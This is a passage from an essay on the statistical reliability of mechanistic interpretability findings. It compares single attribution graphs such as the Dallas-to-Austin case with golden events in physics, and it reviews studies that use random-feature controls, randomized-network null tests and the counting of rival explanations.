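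That problem disappears once someone reports the two sets separately. It is harder to notice when the division lies inside the network. Suppose two models each complete 1,000 prompts about capital cities, and each contains two routes to the answer. Route A goes through the state, as in the Dallas graph, and Route B is a memorized link between the city and the capital. The first model uses only Route A on 600 of the prompts and only Route B on the other 400. The second uses both routes on every prompt. A researcher disables each route in turn and measures how much of the correct answer's score remains:

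| | Without Route A | Without Route B |
|---|---|---|
| First model, 600 prompts | 0% | 100% |
| First model, other 400 prompts | 100% | 0% |
| First model, average | 40% | 60% |
| Second model, every prompt | 40% | 60% |

The two models have identical averages, and a circuit containing both routes would be 100% faithful to either one. A diagram of that circuit would correctly describe every run of the second model but no run of the first, which never uses both routes together.

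The researcher could find the difference in her own data by looking at the thousand separate scores. After she disables Route A, each score is either 0% or 100% in the first model, while every score is 40% in the second. An accurate attribution graph for one prompt would also distinguish the models, since it would show one route in the first and two in the second. But if she drew it for one of the 600 prompts, she would not learn that the first model has a Route B.

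## Whether one studied case stands for the rest

Galison found that treating a golden event as evidence assumes that particles of one kind are alike in every way that matters. Quantum mechanics supports this assumption independently of any photograph. In it, two electrons are so alike that exchanging them changes no prediction, and the structure of atoms depends on this.

One prompt is not guaranteed to represent others of its kind, because people group prompts by meaning and a network may handle prompts in the same group differently. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a network may have memorized the answer because Dallas and Austin appeared together so often in its training text. For a less famous city, it may have to identify the state first. An attribution graph for one of these cities would then be a poor guide to how the network handles the other.

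The same weights process every prompt. This is some reason to expect a mechanism to appear on more than one prompt, since training is unlikely to produce an elaborate mechanism for a single question. But only a tiny fraction of a transcoder's features are active on any one token, so two prompts can still have few active features in common.

### What a rerun can settle

The counter physicist's warning that anything can happen once covers two worries, that the event may have been an accident and that it may have been real but untypical. Cabrera could not rule out an accident, because he could not repeat the event of 14 February 1982 with a better sensor on the wire. An interpretability researcher can rerun the prompt and record something she neglected the first time.

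Reruns and interventions therefore address the first worry very well, but the second much less. Even the swaps that made Claude 3.5 Haiku name other capitals all started from the same sentence about Dallas. To learn whether that sentence is typical, a researcher has to try other sentences, and how she chooses them matters as much as how many she tries.

### Two sums

The first sum concerns persuasive mistakes. Assume that 2% of attribution graphs look convincing by chance, although the story a researcher reads into them is wrong. If she examines 100 graphs, the probability that at least one will mislead her in this way is

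1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If 2% of graphs are misleading, a researcher who looks at 35 will more likely than not see at least one that misleads. A reader who sees only the published graph can't tell whether it was the first she looked at or the hundredth. If only one misleading graph in 20 would also pass a test by intervention, the share that mislead falls from 2% to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one in 100 attempts falls to about 10%.

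The second sum assumes that the graph is correct and concerns how common its mechanism is. If the mechanism operates on a share *p* of prompts, a randomly drawn prompt will show it with probability *p*. A 95% lower bound is the smallest *p* that would give the observed result at least 5% of the time. For one success on one random prompt, that is simply 5%. For *n* successes in *n* random prompts, the bound is the solution of *p*ⁿ = 0.05:

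| Successes in a row | 95% lower bound on how often the mechanism occurs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 59 | 95% |

A hand-picked prompt puts no bound on how often a mechanism operates, because someone who keeps searching for an example can find one even if the mechanism operates on only one prompt in 10,000. Bounds from random samples apply only to the collection the prompts came from, so ten random questions about American capitals don't bound how often the mechanism operates on questions about French ones.

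### Scanning a thousand graphs

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the search for a good example. A researcher can take one or two hours to group the features of one graph by hand. Patel and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-5 mini, which first describes each feature from texts that activate it and then sorts the descriptions into groups called supernodes. This costs about five cents per heavily pruned graph.

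To check the groups, they wrote another prompt that listed a description of a supernode and ten feature descriptions, and asked which one feature belonged to the supernode. Guessing would succeed 10% of the time. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the success rate was 67% for the human groups and 81% to 83% for automatic groups of roughly similar size. Random groups scored 22%, so even a meaningless group can beat guessing.

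They then collected 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia and had Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, predict the next word of each. A second language model rated how interesting the annotated graphs were, using the researchers' criteria. This left ten graphs for people to read, and the researchers found two interesting. In one, the model completed "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The text had not mentioned water, but features for rivers and streams were active. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". In the other, the model was about to name an Academy Award category, and the graph contained separate groups for animation, documentaries and other films.

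The procedure closely resembles the scanning of bubble-chamber film and has the same weakness, since a scanner finds what the list describes. Patel and colleagues had also already filtered out snippets whose next word was too predictable or was a common function word. Reading some of the 990 rejected graphs might be a simpler way to estimate what the screen missed than scanning everything twice, as bubble-chamber laboratories did. If 60 of them, drawn at random, contained nothing interesting, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the rejected graphs were interesting, which would still allow for more than 40 missed graphs.

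The first calculation applies fully to such a search. If 2% of graphs were persuasive by chance, 1,000 of them would contain about 20, twice as many as passed the screen. The river graph may be one of these chance results. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, but roads in this kind of sentence often follow rivers, so the words already in the sentence could activate river features whether or not the model had planned a particular continuation. They describe circuit tracing as a tool for generating hypotheses, and by that standard two finds in 1,000 are a reasonable return for about $50 of annotation.

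### One hundred questions about capitals

The same pipeline can also measure how often a known pattern occurs. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas. Each of the 50 states was the middle step in one question, and the other 50 questions had a country as the middle step. The pipeline found a group of features for the right state or country in 97 of the graphs. The researchers then read the other three. In two, they found suitable features that the pipeline had failed to group, and in the third they found none.

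The questions were not quite a random sample, but nobody chose them for their attractive graphs. Had they been drawn at random from all such questions, 97 successes in 100 would put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at about 92%. The middle step also affected the output. Suppressing its features lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it, including on questions the model had been getting wrong.

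This is far better evidence that the Dallas graph is typical than further study of Dallas could be, although it concerns a different and much smaller model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. But finding features for Texas and showing that they have some effect is an easier test than the swaps that made the original case famous, in which replacing the state made the model answer with the new state's capital.

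### 2,450 swaps

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran that harder test on a large scale, again with Gemma 2. Their program records where each feature in a graph responds on four or five extra prompts about the same concepts, then labels the feature by rule. A feature that responds to the word "Texas" in every prompt gets the label "Texas", and one that responds to the word just before "Austin" gets the label "say Austin". They adjusted the rules on some pilot graphs and froze them before the main experiment, as physicists do in a blind analysis.

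They took one city from each state, which gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs of different states. For each pair, they asked for the capital of the state containing the first city. They suppressed features for the first state with a multiplier of −2, amplified the matching features for the second with a multiplier of 20, and let the model write a continuation. Each prompt involves a city, a state and a capital, so they could swap the features for any of these or for a combination:

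| Features swapped | Hits among 2,450 pairs |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| State | 24.1% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| City and state | 15.8% |
| City and capital | 15.9% |
| All three | 31.5% |

A swap counts as a hit if the output contains the new capital's full name, if the first fragment the model writes is part of that name, or if a distinctive word from the name appears anywhere in the text. Birardi and Paulo adopted this definition after reading outputs that a stricter rule had scored as misses and finding that most of them named the right capital. The change was sensible, but they loosened the cut after seeing the data, so the absolute rates are less secure than the differences between conditions, which they scored by the same definition.

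The 24.1% figure bears most directly on the two-step mechanism. Amplifying features that promote the word "Sacramento" should make the model write "Sacramento" regardless of how it normally finds capitals, so successes with capital features mainly show that the labels are right. State features can succeed only if something later in the network turns a state into its capital. They succeeded for about 590 pairs, so the result is not an isolated case, though it falls far short of a general rule.

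The result for cities is harder to fit to the simplest reading of the Dallas graph, in which the city determines the state and the state determines the capital. On that reading, replacing the city's features should work at least as well as replacing the state's. It worked a third as often, and adding the city to any other combination made the results worse. Birardi and Paulo think city features represent what the model reads rather than what it should write, so amplifying them disrupts the output.

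A miss does not prove that the model used another route, because the labels may have been wrong, the multiplier may have been too strong, or the model may barely have known the capital. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked as targets, and their capitals were often not the model's first choice even without interference. Because success depends partly on the target, the 2,450 pairs are not independent trials. If all the pairs with the same target succeeded or failed together, the standard error on the 43.6% would be 7 percentage points instead of 1.

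### Random features as a comparison

For each pair, Birardi and Paulo also drew three sets of random features from outside every relevant group, matching the number of labelled features in each layer. They report this comparison for swaps of all three concepts together, where the labelled features hit in 31.4% of cases and the random ones in 4.6%. The random rate happens to be close to the one in 20 assumed earlier for wrong graphs that survive an intervention.

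Random features removed the original answer almost as often as the labelled ones did, in 83% of runs compared with 93%. In the three other subjects that Birardi and Paulo tested, random features removed it more often. So a researcher who suppresses "Texas" features and sees "Austin" disappear has learned very little about the label. The new answer is more informative, because a disrupted computation could easily stop producing "Austin" but would seldom produce the capital of the particular state she chose.

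The other subjects were the authors of books with a given character, the founders of companies with a given product, and the first names of painters:

| Subject | Pairs | All three concepts | Random features | Best fixed combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 4.6% | 43.6% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 0.0% | 66.7% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 0.5% | 34.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 0.0% | 6.7% |

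The task has much the same structure in each category, with one fact leading to another, but the success rates differ tenfold. Someone who had studied only books or only paintings would have formed a very different view of the method.

Birardi and Paulo's headline figure for capitals, 72.8%, is higher than any in these tables. They let each pair use whichever of the seven combinations worked best, which gives 69.8%, and then searched for a better multiplier where all seven had failed. Seven tries also make a chance success more likely. If random sets succeed 4.6% of the time, the probability of at least one success in seven independent tries is 28%, so that would be the proper comparison for 69.8%. Birardi and Paulo instead compare the 72.8% with the best of three random sets, for which they give 0.7%. That is inconsistent with the 4.6%, because the best of three tries can't succeed less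 often than the average one. The labelled features do much better than random sets on either figure, but how much better depends on which is correct.

Another comparison avoids this difficulty. The Dallas graph also has a human annotation, with 22 labelled features. Birardi and Paulo tried to redirect the other 49 states to Austin using this annotation, and succeeded for 38. They succeeded for 40 using their automatic labels. They succeeded for none when they shuffled the labels among the 22 human-chosen features, even though they allowed the same seven combinations and the same search for a multiplier.

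They also found that their own starting example, though not faulty, was atypical. Their early analysis, like the best-known swap in the original study, paired Dallas with Oakland. On a measure of how consistently two graphs use the features they share, this pair ranked at about the 93rd percentile of all pairs of states, and the average was 10 to 15 percentage points lower than this pair had suggested.

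Isolated examples from this experiment could give a reader almost any impression of it. In one swap, the model stopped attributing Holden Caulfield to J. D. Salinger and gave "Suzanne", the first name of the author of *The Hunger Games*, a probability of about 95%. In another, Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer from Kansas to New Hampshire, but the model wrote about Oklahoma City instead. They warn that such case studies "select for extremes", and they base their general claims on the full set of pairs.

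Both large tests used the same small model and the same kind of question, but the middle step appeared in 97% of graphs in one test, while swapping it controlled the answer in 24% of attempts in the other. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the tests used different transcoders and different ways of labelling features, but most of the gap probably comes from the difference between taking part in a computation and controlling its result. Any estimate of how common the Dallas mechanism is therefore needs to specify which of the two it measures.

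### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A null test can use random features inside a trained model or, more drastically, replace the model's weights with random numbers. Neuroscientists ran a null test in 2009 by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to follow the task. A scan measures thousands of small volumes separately, and the researchers had not corrected for testing so many. If one volume in 1,000 passes a test by chance, about 50 will pass in a scan of 50,000.

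In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect similar results for interpretability methods on both sides of the comparison with physics. Among the more pictorial methods, saliency maps can still look plausible after researchers randomize the network's weights, and searches for circuits can produce several incompatible explanations of a random network. Among the dataset-wide methods, probes can read properties from random activations, and scores for how well a proposed algorithm matches a network can be high even when the network has learned nothing. They do not include a test of attribution graphs.

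The paper's own example uses BERT with random weights. The network had never learned from any text, but a simple probe could still predict better than chance whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Unlike the salmon's apparent response to social situations, this result reflects something real about the sentence, though nothing the network has learned. Random weights scramble the numbers that stand for the words without erasing them, so a probe can learn that whatever "awful" turns into usually means a bad review.

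Méloux and colleagues propose to compare every result with results from randomized copies of the same network. If *B* is the number of copies, the probability they assign to a score at least this good arising from random computation is

(1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

One test compared probes on trained BERT with probes on 20 random copies of the model. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, probes for the location of named places did clearly better in the final layers than on copies with random layers.

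A test with only twenty random copies can miss a real difference. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so if just one copy does as well as trained BERT by chance, the p-value rises to 9.5% and the layer fails at the usual 5% level. Trained BERT's advantage over the random copies did grow in later layers, and a test with more copies might have confirmed it there.

### Good labels for random features

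Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several randomized versions of those models. For 100 features from each autoencoder, they asked a language model to describe what activated the feature. In a second prompt, they gave it the description and some marked words, and asked which of the words had activated the feature. If the description is good, the answers should be right.

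In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomized versions overlapped. The scoring was not broken, because a control in which Heap and colleagues replaced every word with fresh noise each time it appeared scored near chance. Trained versions kept an advantage in the smallest models, so the test was worse at telling trained from randomized versions in the larger models, where researchers most need it.

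The features themselves were different. Those from randomized networks tended to respond to one word or a handful of words, at every depth. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

−sum of *p* × log *p*,

where *p* is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on each word. With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds only to "river" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different words has an entropy of 3. Descriptions of both can be perfectly accurate. "Responds to the word river" is a true statement about a feature of a random network, and it earns a high score, but training had nothing to do with it.

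Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is weak evidence that autoencoders have found anything the model learned, not that autoencoders fail on trained models. The automatic groups in the Wikipedia study scored well on a related kind of test, so the same caution applies to them.

A detailed case can do better here than the average. In the Dallas graph, the features labelled "Texas" are active although the prompt doesn't contain that word, so they can't merely be responding to it. Something has to connect Dallas with Texas, and there is no reason to expect that connection in a random network. The capital swaps can't be repeated on a random network, because it has no correct answers to redirect. Random networks are therefore a good null test for labels and probes, but a swap needs a comparison within the trained model, such as random features or shuffled labels.

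### Several perfect explanations of one network

Explanations can also be wrong for reasons other than chance. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a very small network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A program can do this in more than one way. For example, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accept either.

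The network had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to examine exhaustively. The researchers tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. This gave 45,543 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

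They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interventions did not single out the right explanation, even though the researchers could make any intervention they wanted.

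Larger networks had more rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. This suggests that a network with more to do allows fewer rival explanations of how it works. A language model has to handle vastly more inputs than XOR, which has only four, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added. But a language model also has vastly more parts, and nobody can count its circuits in this way.

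Anderson had only two known particles to rule out, and he could calculate what each would have done in his chamber. The XOR network has tens of thousands of alternative explanations, and all of them pass the tests. A clearer example or a larger sample of the same tests would not reduce their number. A researcher would need a test for which the explanations predict different results.

### Explanations as estimates

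In the paper on dead salmons, Méloux and colleagues propose a general remedy, which is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher has to state three things in advance: which questions about the network the explanation should answer, and how often each kind comes up; what form the explanation may take, such as a circuit or a probe; and how to measure its errors. The quality of an explanation *e* is then its average error,

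*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, answer predicted by *e*),

where *D* measures the difference between the two answers. Since nobody can put every question to the network, the researcher estimates *L* from a sample and reports how uncertain the estimate is. If several explanations share the lowest possible error, as in the XOR network, the questions do not determine an answer and she should say so.

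The capital swaps show how this would work. Suppose the questions are the 2,450 swaps of state features, the explanation is that the model looks up the capital of whatever state those features represent, and *D* is 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss. The average error is then 75.9%. That figure includes every failure of the labels and the multiplier as well as any failure of the two-step account, so a researcher who wants to test the two-step mechanism alone needs a different set of questions, perhaps only those on which the labels have passed a separate check.

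For anyone with a single striking graph, the most useful part of the proposal is its first requirement, to state which collection of cases the explanation covers. A physicist who photographs a positron doesn't have to say which other positrons she has in mind, but an interpretability researcher has to specify her prompts, because a mechanism may be universal in one collection and rare in another. "This prompt", "questions about American capitals" and "questions that need two facts" are different collections, and a mechanism that is universal in the first may be rare in the last. One difficulty with the proposal is that the researcher has to choose the collection and its proportions herself. In a study of 1,000 easy questions and ten hard ones, an explanation that fails on all the hard ones will still have a low average error.

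Work on planning in poetry has begun to move from a single case to measurements of this kind. The case was a couplet in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for "rabbit" active before it began the second line. Patel and colleagues cite it as an example of attribution graphs supplying a hypothesis and later papers setting out to characterize the behaviour. Birardi and Paulo describe one of those papers, a 2026 study in which Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen examined rhyme planning with the same kind of graph but set two conditions for a claim of planning. Features for the planned word must be active before the model writes it, and changing them must change what it writes. A single couplet can fail either condition, and a researcher can also test a random sample of couplets and count how many pass.
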